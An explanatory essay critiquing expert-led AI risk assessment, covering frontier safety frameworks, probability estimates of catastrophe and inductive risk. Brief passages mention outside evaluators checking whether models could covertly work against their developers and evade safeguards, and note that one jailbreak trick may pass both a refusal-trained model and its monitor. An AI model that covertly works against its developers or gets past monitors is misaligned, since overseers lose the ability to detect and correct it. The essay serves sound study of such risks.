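# Expert risk assessment and public deliberation: the critique of technocratic approaches to AI risk

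## What technocratic risk assessment is and what its critics claim

Technocratic risk assessment relies mainly on expert analysis to decide what to do about a danger. Specialists estimate the probability and severity of a harm, then compare the result with a level considered tolerable. The public has little part in either step. Regulators have long assessed reactors and aircraft this way, and AI developers have adopted parts of the method for their own systems. Critics object to the quality of the estimates, the value judgements within the analysis, and the standing of the people who carry it out. Defenders answer that nobody can judge a technical danger without understanding the technology.

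### A release decision

In September 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, had to make a decision about a new model named Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model could, given suitable tools and access, find previously unknown security flaws and devise attacks on many well-defended systems, with no human directing the individual steps. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its published policy on dangerous capabilities, bars the release of a model that reaches the level High until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the level Critical, which OpenAI assigned to Astra, the same condition also applies during development.

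Much of this decision depends on facts, such as whether the model can break into real systems or only test ones, how many people would try to misuse it, how often the safeguards would stop them, and how much damage a successful attack would do. These questions have true answers, even if nobody knows them on the day of release.

Tests of Astra cannot establish what "sufficiently" requires, because how much remaining danger is acceptable depends on what people get in return and on who they are. The benefit OpenAI names is that models of this kind should help defenders find and repair weaknesses before attackers do. A large software firm with its own security staff can use that help at once, but a small clinic on old software that never chose to be involved with Astra may get mostly the danger. Someone has to decide whether that exchange is fair. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives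 a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, as an example of one that OpenAI chose to hold back because there was not enough time to meet the company's own safety standards.

### Technocracy, strong and weak

In the strong sense of technocracy, experts make the decisions in every field of policy, and their technical knowledge, rather than an election, entitles them to do so. Pure cases are hard to find. In the weak sense, an elected government keeps its general authority but delegates particular decisions to experts. Christensen, Holst and Molander (2022), in *Expertise, policy-making and democracy*, give the example of interest rates, which many countries let independent central banks set. They distinguish this delegated power from advice, where experts may strongly influence how politicians see a problem but the politicians still decide. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) defines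 technocracy more loosely as decision making led by experts, which could cover both delegation and advice.

The dispute over AI is mostly about technocracy in the weak sense. People disagree about who should decide whether a given model is too dangerous, but hardly anyone proposes that engineers should govern a country. The comparison with central banks is imperfect because a parliament can give a central bank its task by statute and take it back, while an AI developer often decides whether to release a model simply because it owns the model.

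### How an assessment runs

Risk, in the narrow technical sense, is the probability of a harm combined with its severity. A hazard is only the source of the harm. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, take the ocean as their example: it is a hazard to everyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small in a liner. They reduce the analysis of risk to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it happens, what are the consequences? The answers fill a table in which each row holds a scenario s, its probability p and its damage x, and the risk is the whole table:

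R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N.

Kaplan and Garrick reject "probability times consequence", the common shorthand for risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths and the certainty of ten deaths both multiply to ten, but few people would regard them as the same prospect. They recommend a curve that gives, for every level of damage, the probability of at least that much damage. Many assessments fall far short of this. Paté-Cornell (2025) points out in *Quantitative Risk Analysis* that a qualitative assessment generally ends in an adjective, such as a "small" risk.

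Organisations have built a standard sequence around these questions. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sets it out in five stages, following international standards. The organisation first plans the assessment by setting its scope and the criteria for judging the result. It then identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of the harms, compares the estimates with the criteria, and mitigates any risk that exceeds them. After mitigation, it reassesses the risk and repeats the cycle until the risk is acceptable or it abandons the release.

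In an example adapted from the same paper, a criminal group with moderate resources attacks small firms with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. In the middle of the sequence, the analysts might split the attack into steps (collecting e-mail addresses, writing the malicious code, composing a convincing message), estimate how much time and skill the AI model saves at each one, and work out how many more attacks would succeed and what losses would result.

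The comparison needs a risk acceptance criterion, or risk tolerance, a stated level of risk above which an activity may not go ahead. Ziosi and colleagues report that in American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The regulator sets this limit, and manufacturers have to meet it. For British nuclear plants, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, safety engineers commonly require risk to be reduced as far as is reasonably practicable.

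Kaplan and Garrick explain why numbers of this kind cannot be engineering findings, even though they look like them. They argue that no risk is acceptable in isolation. A rational person takes a risk only to gain a benefit, and refuses it if the same benefit is available with less risk. The limit for aircraft therefore depends on an earlier judgement that flying is worth some deaths.

AI developers seldom state such a limit. Most instead use a capability threshold, a level of AI ability that triggers safeguards and stands in for a level of risk. OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds are examples. Capability thresholds are convenient because developers can test what a model can do far more easily than they can estimate how many people it might harm. Ziosi and colleagues argue that these thresholds reflect the possibility of harm but often leave out the circumstances, such as how many attackers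 there are and what they want.

Many developers also argue from marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as existing tools. The estimate therefore depends on the baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found comparisons with human performance, an earlier state of the world, the company's previous model and competitors' models. A moving baseline can hide a steady rise in risk. If each of five successive models is 10% riskier than the one before, each release looks like a small increase, but the total risk rises by about 61%.

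### Who assesses AI risk in late 2026

AI developers do most of this risk assessment themselves, each under its own policy, generally called a frontier safety framework. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then advises on whether the model is "safe enough to deploy", according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The company's leadership can approve or reject the advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

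Outside evaluators are gaining closer access to AI developers' systems. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that will examine its systems from within. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will study alignment (whether a model behaves as its makers intend) and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

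People have long worried about how independent such work can be. Ziosi and colleagues recount that in many early "external" audits, the developer picked and paid the assessor, defined the scope, and could sometimes block an unwelcome result. OpenAI's arrangement at least addresses the problem, with protocols on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

Governments have their own specialists, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models and issues technical guidance. Two other efforts assess the state of knowledge without ruling on particular models. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the research. He also co-chairs the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the United Nations created in 2025 and appointed members to in February 2026. According to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against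 ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*, the panel's mandate is to advance scientific understanding and inform UN deliberations. Bengio told reporters, according to the same article, that one must separate what scientists know about AI risks from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, and that experts still disagree about the extrapolations.

### Three claims against it

Critics often run three complaints together that need different evidence.

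The epistemic claim is that the numbers are unreliable. No relevant historical data exist for a loss of human control over AI, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that a numerical score can give a false sense of precision. Risk researchers use the term deep uncertainty for cases where the possible outcomes may be known but no well-founded probabilities exist. In such cases, Kaplan and Garrick's second question, how likely an outcome is, has no good answer. Developers concede part of this. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) quotes OpenAI's remark of December 2026 that models must behave as intended in "far more situations than we can ever test". The claim is largely empirical, so a good record of forecasts would count against it.

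The evaluative claim is that an analysis contains value choices even when its figures are right. *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis* describes the simplest version of the method, in which the analyst converts every risk, cost and benefit into dollars and adds them up. Its example is a proposal to coat fresh vegetables with a carcinogenic wax so that they keep longer. Cancer among the workers counts as a cost and reduced spoilage as a benefit, so the analyst has to put a price on a case of cancer. Economists can derive one from the extra wages that people accept for dangerous jobs, but using that price is itself a value choice. Fischhoff, in *Acceptable Risk*, lists considerations that the probability of death alone leaves out: whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether anyone compensates them, and what the alternatives offer.

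Even a careful ranking of AI risks by severity does not settle what to do about them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts on how severe various risks are, but acknowledges that it did not ask which risks anyone could reduce, or at what cost. A moderate harm with a cheap remedy may deserve attention before a more severe one, and a catastrophe that nobody can prevent by technical means may call for a halt to deployment.

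The critics' political claim is that experts lack the right to impose risk on people who have not agreed to it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) accuses AI technologists of setting the risk tolerances for their own systems without democratic deliberation. It cites Chauncey Starr, an engineer and pioneer of quantified risk, who considered it a mark of an autocratic society when technical experts move from assessing risks to deciding about them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes more rigorous expert management but accepts the principle. It argues that regulators should set the tolerance through democratically legitimate processes, and that developers now set it implicitly through their choice of safeguards. Developers can fall far short of this in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer a score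 of zero on this point because it found no sign that the developer had asked the public or a regulator what level of risk they would accept.

Some experts share the discomfort. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey by Uuk and colleagues in which between 51 and 78% of AI specialists agreed that third parties should set the thresholds for intolerable risk. These specialists opposed letting companies set their own thresholds, but they did not necessarily want the public to set them, since a government agency staffed by engineers would also be a third party.

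Each claim can be true without the others. If the probabilities were perfect, the epistemic claim would fail but the political one would remain, because a person exposed to a known one-in-a-million danger may still object that nobody asked them. Similarly, a popular vote would not improve a bad estimate.

### The basic defence, and public deliberation

One argument for leaving decisions about AI risk to experts is that the risks are technical, and most people cannot check a specialist's reasoning. Christensen and colleagues give the example of the coronavirus pandemic, when even clever, well-educated people outside the field could not directly assess a virologist's explanations. Decisions may also be urgent, because AI models change quickly and a flaw in a released model can do harm within days, while a wide consultation takes months. Untrained judgement also errs in known ways. After a disaster,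 for example, people buy large amounts of insurance, yet when pressed they often say a repetition is no more likely than before. Quantifying risks can help discipline such judgements, and Kaplan and Garrick say that in their experience, including in the courtroom, it reduces confusion in public disputes.

This is a strong case for consulting experts but a weaker one for letting them decide. Christensen and colleagues note that an epidemiologist knows more than most people about how a virus spreads but has no special knowledge of how to weigh deaths against civil liberties. One traditional solution is for citizens or their representatives to choose the ends and for experts to find the means. This works to the extent that ends and means can be separated, which the evaluative claim puts in doubt.

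Critics who want the public involved usually mean public deliberation rather than opinion polls. In public deliberation, ordinary people discuss evidence, with time to reflect, and try to reach a collective judgement. Its best-known form is the citizens' assembly, a group chosen by lot to mirror the population, which hears evidence, deliberates and makes recommendations. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) answers the objection that AI is too complex for such a group by arguing that assemblies have reached informed decisions on similarly complex problems, with teaching and expert consultation to close the gap in knowledge.

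Mixed arrangements are also possible. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) addresses the related question of which values an AI system should follow. It distinguishes "epistocratic" approaches, which settle the answer from above, from democratic ones, which leave it to the people affected, and allows for combinations. A citizens' assembly is already something of a mixture, since its members depend on experts for their evidence, and any errors in the experts' probabilities will carry over into its deliberations.

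## Arguments about probability: what the numbers can and cannot express

Citizens' assemblies, regulators and company boards that rely on experts' probabilities need to know how reliable they are. Most of the debate about this goes back to a distinction that the economist Frank Knight drew in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" to mean uncertainty that people can measure. An insurer with a million drivers faces risk, because last year's accidents show roughly how many to expect next year. A firm about to sell a product unlike any before it has no such record, so it faces what Knight called uncertainty. According to *Toward a Commonly Shared Public Policy Perspective for Analyzing Risk Coping Strategies*, he held that people in the firm's position could still form subjective estimates. Much of the later argument is about how far anyone should trust those estimates.

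### Four states of knowledge

Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, added that people may lack a clear idea of what the outcomes are, as well as not knowing how likely they are. His *Inclusive deliberation and scientific expertise* combines the two problems in a table with four cells. His cases come largely from biotechnology and energy, but AI harms fit the same cells.

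| | Outcomes well defined | Outcomes poorly defined |
|---|---|---|
| **Some basis for probabilities** | Risk: a bank's fraud filter blocks honest customers' payments | Ambiguity: people become attached to a companion chatbot |
| **No basis for probabilities** | Uncertainty: someone uses an AI model to build a biological weapon | Ignorance: a harm that nobody has thought of yet |

The fraud filter is a case of risk because the bank handles millions of payments and can count the mistakes. Stirling accepts that risk methods can work well in cases like this, such as airline safety or the epidemiology of familiar diseases.

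A biological weapon is just as easy to define, but Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, give it as an example of an event so rare or so far in the future that nobody can measure its probability. This cell corresponds to deep uncertainty.

The maker of the companion chatbot can count how many people talk to it every day and how many say they would miss it, but people could still disagree about whether this attachment is an injury or a comfort. Stirling (2012), in *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience*, points out that such ambiguity can persist even after the outcome has happened. He says much of the controversy over genetically modified crops was about what counted as harm: damage to health, to ecosystems, to rural livelihoods, or to farmers' control over their seed.

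No example can properly illustrate ignorance, because describing a harm moves it into another category. Stirling instead uses past surprises, such as chemicals that seemed harmless but turned out to damage the ozone layer. The early warnings came from outside formal risk assessment. *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) includes AI among the fields whose combined prospects are even less predictable than those surprises were.

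In *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, Fry (2025) places some AI harms in this cell and criticises the European Union's AI Act for sorting systems into classes of "risk" as if somebody had worked out the probabilities. One of Fry's examples, ChaosGPT, belongs under uncertainty instead. It was an agent that a developer ran on GPT-4 with the aim of destroying humanity, and deliberate misuse is a danger that people can describe. Fry's criticism of the Act is sounder, since Gasiola and colleagues found no specific method for calculating risk in either the Act's impact assessment or the later guidelines.

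Specialists can disagree about which cell of Stirling's table a danger belongs in, and he does not claim that the cells are objective. The table alone is therefore not enough to decide when to calculate a probability.

Estimates of even well-studied risks can be misleadingly precise. Stirling compared 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies, one of the most mature fields of quantitative risk comparison. Many of the studies gave tiny uncertainty ranges or none, yet their results differed by many orders of magnitude and could support almost any ranking of the technologies. Because the studies expressed harm as an economic cost, some of this spread may come from how they priced harm rather than from their probabilities. Someone who read only one study could not have known how much its results depended on its assumptions.

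### The casino and the jungle

In *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2005) argues that risk analysts habitually treat decisions about new technologies as if the probabilities were known, which can create an illusion of control. Analysts with what he calls the "tuxedo syndrome" proceed as if they were in a casino, where a gambler at a fair roulette table can work out the odds exactly. Hansson thinks their position is more like that of an explorer entering an unknown jungle. The explorer knows that there are tigers and poisonous snakes but can only guess the chance of an attack, and the jungle may also contain dangerous species that nobody has discovered.

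Where accident statistics do not exist, analysts often list the chains of events that could lead to a disaster, estimate the probability of each link and multiply. Hansson gives the example of an accident that happens only if two safety valves fail in the same year, when each has a 1-in-500 chance of failing. Multiplying gives 1 in 250,000, which is correct only if the failures are independent. If the same careless crew maintains both valves, or if both fail at high temperatures, the true figure could be much closer to 1 in 500. AI safeguards can share weaknesses too. For example, the same trick may get past both a model trained to refuse dangerous requests and a second model that monitors its answers.

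There is also no method for finding every chain of events that could lead to a disaster. Hansson still considers the exercise worthwhile because it can reveal weak points in a system, but he does not think it can determine the total risk. An analyst who uses it to decide which valve to replace or safeguard to strengthen is not guilty of the tuxedo syndrome.

### Where a probability of extinction could come from

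In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom because of a probability estimate owes them an explanation of that estimate. They see only three ways to convince a sceptic: the frequency of past events, a model of how the event would happen, or the forecaster's own judgement.

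Insurers estimate a driver's risk from how often similar drivers have accidents. Statisticians call those similar drivers a reference class. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They admit that the difference from insurance is one of degree. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, has argued that even a Greek exit from the eurozone, which had no precedent, belonged to wider classes such as failed negotiations.

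This step of the argument is convincing for extinction, but less so for fraud or software failures, where cases accumulate. But the lack of a reference class also prevents anyone from showing that the danger is small, as a reader noted in a comment under Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. The essay also asserts that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, which is another claim about probability and needs its own basis.

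A good model of the mechanism can make up for missing frequency data. No recorded asteroid impact has ended civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to larger ones. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The nearest equivalent for AI is a set of estimates that assume human-level AI would need about as much computation as a human brain. Even if that assumption were right, the estimates would not show whether people could control such a system. For AI, the critics are therefore right about the overall probability, although evaluators can measure parts of the problem, such as how often a particular safeguard fails.

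The remaining basis for a probability estimate is judgement. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median specialist in forecasting put it at 0.38%. Forecasters can cite their past accuracy as a reason to trust their estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that a record of predicting elections is no evidence of skill at predicting something as different as extinction from AI.

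They add a much weaker argument from statistics. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. Telling the two apart would take, by their calculation, about a hundred million forecasts under one standard measure of accuracy and about a trillion under another. They conclude that nobody can detect a systematic overestimate of rare dangers.

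The calculation assumes that the two forecasters judge different sets of events, so luck outweighs the small difference in skill. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. With the other assumptions unchanged, about a hundred thousand shared questions would be enough, or only about a thousand if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Larger errors are easier to detect. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and none of them happens, either the forecasts were too high or something with a probability of about 5% has occurred. So a tendency to exaggerate the probability of rare events is detectable, at least for kinds of events with enough cases to collect. The earlier objection still applies, because forecasts of 300 floods and bankruptcies may be little guide to forecasts about AI.

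Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They deliberately leave aside possible reasons for underestimates because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict others.

### A probability of what?

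A probability means little unless one knows which event it refers to. Gasiola and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast with a 40% chance of rain. This could mean that it rained at some point on 40% of similar past days, or that rain will fall for about 40% of the day, in which case some rain is nearly certain.

AI systems make the difference much larger because so many people use them. Suppose that a chatbot has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a serious harm in any single conversation, and that it holds a billion independent conversations a year. The chance of at least one such harm in the year is:

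1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000,000)^1,000,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/e ≈ 0.63.

The company can truthfully describe the harm as a one-in-a-billion event while a regulator describes it as more likely than not in a given year. The calculation also assumes that the harms occur independently. If they came in batches of a thousand, perhaps because users copied a dangerous prompt from one another, the average would still be one harm a year, but the chance of any harm in a given year would fall to about 0.1%, and a year with any harm would have at least a thousand.

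Definitions can also make a forecast sound more important than it is. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether machines would reach parity with human intelligence before 2040. The question defined parity by performance in graduate examinations in mathematics, physics and computer science, and the forecasters' combined answer was 96%. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the 96% but thought this definition made the forecast nearly useless for policy.

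When a forecaster gives a probability of extinction, it is often unclear what they assume people will do to prevent it. Another reader of the essay contrasted AI with asteroids, whose danger one can estimate by assuming that nobody intervenes. AI has no obvious "no intervention" case, because AI companies make their systems more controllable as part of ordinary product development. A government deciding on a new safety law needs to know how much the law would lower the probability of extinction, which a single estimate of that probability does not show.

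A similar problem arises when testing finds no harm. If a company tests a thousand conversations and sees no harm, the observed frequency is zero. A Bayesian, who starts with a prior estimate and revises it with evidence, would report a small positive number instead. A cautious statistician might report an upper bound of about 0.3%. At a billion conversations a year, that bound would allow up to three million harms.

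Gasiola and colleagues warn that the first of these methods rewards a company for collecting less data, since a harm that nobody observes gets a probability of zero. They call this kind of manoeuvre "risk hacking". The AI Act leaves room for it, because a company can declare that its system poses no significant risk even if the system falls within certain high-risk uses. Gasiola and colleagues propose requiring estimates under several interpretations. This would make it harder for a company to choose only the flattering definition, though it would not make a poor estimate accurate.

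### How people respond

Many AI harms also depend on what people do. To estimate the danger of releasing a model, experts have to predict how many criminals will use it, how quickly clinics and firms will fix their software, and whether a competitor will respond with something riskier. The political theorist Jeffrey Friedman argues in *Power Without Knowledge* (2019) that experts are bad at such predictions.

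Moore (2021), in *Architects and Engineers*, sets out Friedman's argument that policies work by changing people's behaviour, which depends on how they interpret their situation. People interpret their situations differently because they have encountered different ideas during their lives. In his account, economists often avoid this difficulty by assuming that people know the best response to an incentive. Experts become overconfident because they do not notice what they are missing, and the demand for predictions favours the most confident among them.

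Friedman allows that shared norms can make behaviour predictable in some areas, although nobody can say in advance which. Driving must be one of them, because drivers' behaviour affects nearly all car accidents, yet Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that insurers' estimates of accident risk might vary by only about 20% depending on which past data they use. Criminals' use of a new AI model is harder to predict, because their tools keep changing and they have good reason to do what defenders do not expect.

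Friedman's argument gives little support to replacing experts with public deliberation, because he thinks that ordinary citizens who propose solutions for a whole society lack the same knowledge that experts lack. He would rather let people leave a provider that serves them badly and choose another. Moore objects that somebody must still decide which problems people can escape this way. A householder can build a wall against a flood, but the wall sends the water to the neighbours. Likewise, someone who dislikes a chatbot can switch to another, but a hospital cannot opt out of being attacked by someone using it.

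### Replies in defence of numbers

Bayesians treat a probability as a degree of belief, so they are willing to assign one to an event that has never happened. They can add that anyone who decides whether to take a risk implies a probability, even without stating one. Suppose withholding a model would cost society $1 billion in lost benefits, and releasing it might cause a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. A board that wants to minimise expected losses should release the model only if the chance of catastrophe is below one in a thousand. If it releases the model without stating a probability, it has acted as if the chance were below that level, but outsiders have no figure to dispute.

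This is a good argument for writing estimates down. It is a weaker objection to the critics than it might seem, because Narayanan and Kapoor do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and Stirling accepts that people can assign subjective probabilities under uncertainty. He denies that these yield a single objective value, and so thinks that calculation should "only serve, not drive" the assessment. The board's decision also implies only an upper limit on the probability, not an estimate of it, and only if the board accepts both dollar figures and wants to minimise expected losses. If the board followed a precautionary rule, its decision would imply no such limit.

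Defenders can also give a range instead of a single figure. Suppose specialists agree only that the chance of catastrophe lies between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 50. The board's ceiling of 1 in 1,000 falls inside this range, so the board can see that the estimate does not settle the decision. If the whole range lay above the ceiling, even the most optimistic estimate would count against release.

A range is an honest way to express doubt about a probability, but someone still has to decide how to use it. According to Gasiola and colleagues, regulators can use the upper end to err on the side of caution or the lower end to avoid unnecessary regulation. The choice depends on whether too little regulation or too much would be worse. The ends of the range also need a basis, and Narayanan and Kapoor point out that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong.

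The Cambridge philosopher Huw Price offers a defence that needs much less precision. Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. His example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned that rubber seals could fail in the cold. NASA's management said it aimed for a catastrophic failure in no more than 1 launch in 100,000, while its engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Nobody had a large statistical trial, but the managers still had to decide whether to launch. Price thinks rough, disputed probabilities are unavoidable whenever doing nothing is one of the options.

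Price concludes that the burden of proof lies with those who dismiss catastrophic AI risk, the reverse of Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They disagree less than it seems, because Price is asking for attention to the risk, while Narayanan and Kapoor are objecting to restrictions. A weak estimate can justify paying for research or another round of tests, since little would be lost if the danger turned out to be imaginary. Far more would be lost if AI development were halted because of a wrong estimate, and Price's principle does not show how strong the evidence for a halt should be.

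His principle is also open to an objection known as Pascal's mugging. If a tiny probability is enough to justify action, anyone can demand anything by describing a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny, but his answer relies on estimates that Narayanan and Kapoor reject.

Hansson suggests deciding which remote dangers deserve attention without assigning them probabilities. He asks whether acting is more uncertain than not acting, whether the technology is really new, whether its effects are limited in space and time, and whether it disturbs a complex system that people could not restore. Advanced AI plausibly meets the novelty criterion, and its effects may not be limited in space, since people can copy software anywhere. Hansson also cites a false alarm from 1969, when a letter in *Nature* claimed that a supposed form of water called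 polywater might convert all the water on Earth and end life. Scientists learned that polywater did not exist only because they ignored the warning and repeated the experiments.

Price's principle needs little precision when it is used only to decide what deserves attention. But when he suggests a tolerable level of risk, he again has to define the event. He takes commercial aviation, with about one serious accident per ten million flights, as a very crude upper limit for AI that could threaten the species. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight. A limit of one in ten million per year would be strict, but the same limit per conversation would permit about a hundred catastrophes a year if there were a billion conversations annually.

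None of these replies supplies the frequencies or the mechanism missing from estimates of extinction risk, so the critics are right that no single estimate of that risk can justify burdensome restrictions by itself. Their case is much weaker against forecasts of well-defined AI milestones, which Narayanan and Kapoor themselves endorse, and against probability ranges given with a stated event, period and assumptions. The replies do not address the problem of ambiguity. Even if a company knew exactly how many people would become attached to its chatbot, someone would still have to decide whether to count that as harm.

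## Ethical and political arguments: hidden values and the right to impose risk

Two assessors can agree on what counts as harm and how likely it is, and still disagree about whether to treat an AI model as dangerous. Each can raise a false alarm by treating a safe model as dangerous, or miss a danger by treating a dangerous model as safe. Testing makes both mistakes less likely but never rules them out, so the assessors have to decide which one to guard against more.

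### Inductive risk

The philosopher Richard Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that scientists make a value judgment whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner held that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people should want far more evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

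Rudner also wondered how sure the physicists of the Manhattan Project needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) quotes the physicists' report, which found such a reaction very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The project tested the bomb in July 1945 with some doubt remaining.

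Philosophers call the danger of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim inductive risk. A little algebra shows how it affects a verdict. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Treating the model as dangerous is a mistake only if it is safe, so the expected loss is (1 − p)F. Treating it as safe has an expected loss of pM. An assessor who wants the smaller loss should therefore treat the model as dangerous when

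pM > (1 − p)F, or equivalently p > F / (F + M).

Suppose two assessors both put the probability of danger at 5%. The first thinks a miss would be 99 times as bad as a false alarm, so her threshold for acting is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%, and she acts. The second thinks it would be nine times as bad, so his threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%, and he does not act. At 5%, the verdict depends on whether a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and no test of the model can establish that. This formula assumes that correct verdicts involve no loss and that assessors want to minimise expected loss. Other assumptions would move the threshold, but it would still depend on how bad each mistake is.

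Disputes over the burden of proof for AI are often about inductive risk. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a dispute between the researcher Righetti and two others, Miotti and Wasil. Righetti argues that a model is probably safe in a given respect if it fails a test for that dangerous capability, but not necessarily dangerous if it passes. It might answer questions about biology and still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. On this view, policymakers have to prove the danger. Miotti and Wasil want developers to supply positive evidence of safety, as other high-risk industries do. When the tests leave doubt, Righetti's rule will miss more dangerous models, while Miotti and Wasil's will raise more false alarms.

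Developers make a similar choice when they set a test's alarm level below the level of ability they fear. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls this margin a safety buffer. Engineers may be able to estimate how many more false alarms a wider buffer would cause, but whether the extra protection is worth it depends on F and M. The advice in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* to "err on the side of safety" when data are scarce is also a value judgment, though a reasonable one if misses are much worse than false alarms.

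### Reporting the probability and leaving the verdict to others

In 1956, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied that scientists can report the probability of a hypothesis, without accepting or rejecting it, and let others decide what to do with it. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child and a vet about to inoculate a monkey need different levels of assurance, so they could both use a probability but not the same verdict on the batch. In the same way, the AI evaluators could report 5% and leave F and M to a regulator.

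Rudner had anticipated this reply. He pointed out that a scientist who reports 5% has already accepted the claim that the probability is 5%, and could be wrong about that too. A follower of Jeffrey can answer that holding a degree of belief is different from accepting a claim about it.

Heather Douglas made the more practical objection that the probability a regulator receives already depends on how scientists chose to treat borderline evidence. *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* recounts how philosophers tried to keep values out of the justification of scientific claims, even if values influenced how scientists came up with those claims. Her 2000 article on inductive risk examined studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in rats. Pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat livers disagreed about which ones showed tumours. Counting the borderline cases as tumours risks overstating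 the danger, while leaving them out risks understating it.

AI evaluators also face borderline cases. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts to break into a test network. It succeeds in 40, fails in 40, and in the other 20 finds the flaw but needs a hint to exploit it. Its success rate is 40% or 60%, depending on whether the evaluators count the attempts that needed a hint as successes.

Policymakers may also want a simpler answer than a probability. If a government asks for a rating of low, medium or high, an evaluator who believes the probability is 5% has to decide which label would mislead least. In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Katie Steele grants that critics rightly faulted Rudner's original argument, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. She bases this defense partly on the form in which they have to communicate their results.

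The evaluators could report both 40% and 60% and explain the difference. This is good practice for a few important choices, but a large evaluation involves hundreds, such as which tasks to set and when to stop looking for a better prompt, and no minister could review them all. Jeffrey's division of labour keeps experts from making the final decision, but it therefore cannot remove every value judgement from the number they report. The test results still constrain that number, because evaluators who fear misses can justify counting a borderline break-in as a success, but not a failed attack.

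### Which harms, over what period, and to whom

Assessors must also choose which harms to count. An assessment that counted only deaths would leave out emotional dependence on AI systems and loss of privacy, both of which are in the taxonomy behind *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. Jecker (2024) worries that existential risks, such as human extinction, attract headlines and divert attention from more immediate harms.

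The choice of which scenarios to assess often follows from a wider view of society. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three manifestos. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute fears that a superintelligent AI will wipe out humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen fears stagnation and overregulation. The Distributed AI Research Institute is concerned with communities that technology already harms, and wants people to be free to refuse harmful systems even when engineers can build them. Assessors who started from different manifestos would list different scenarios before estimating any probabilities. The comparison covers only one text from each camp, so it illustrates the range of views without measuring how common each one is.

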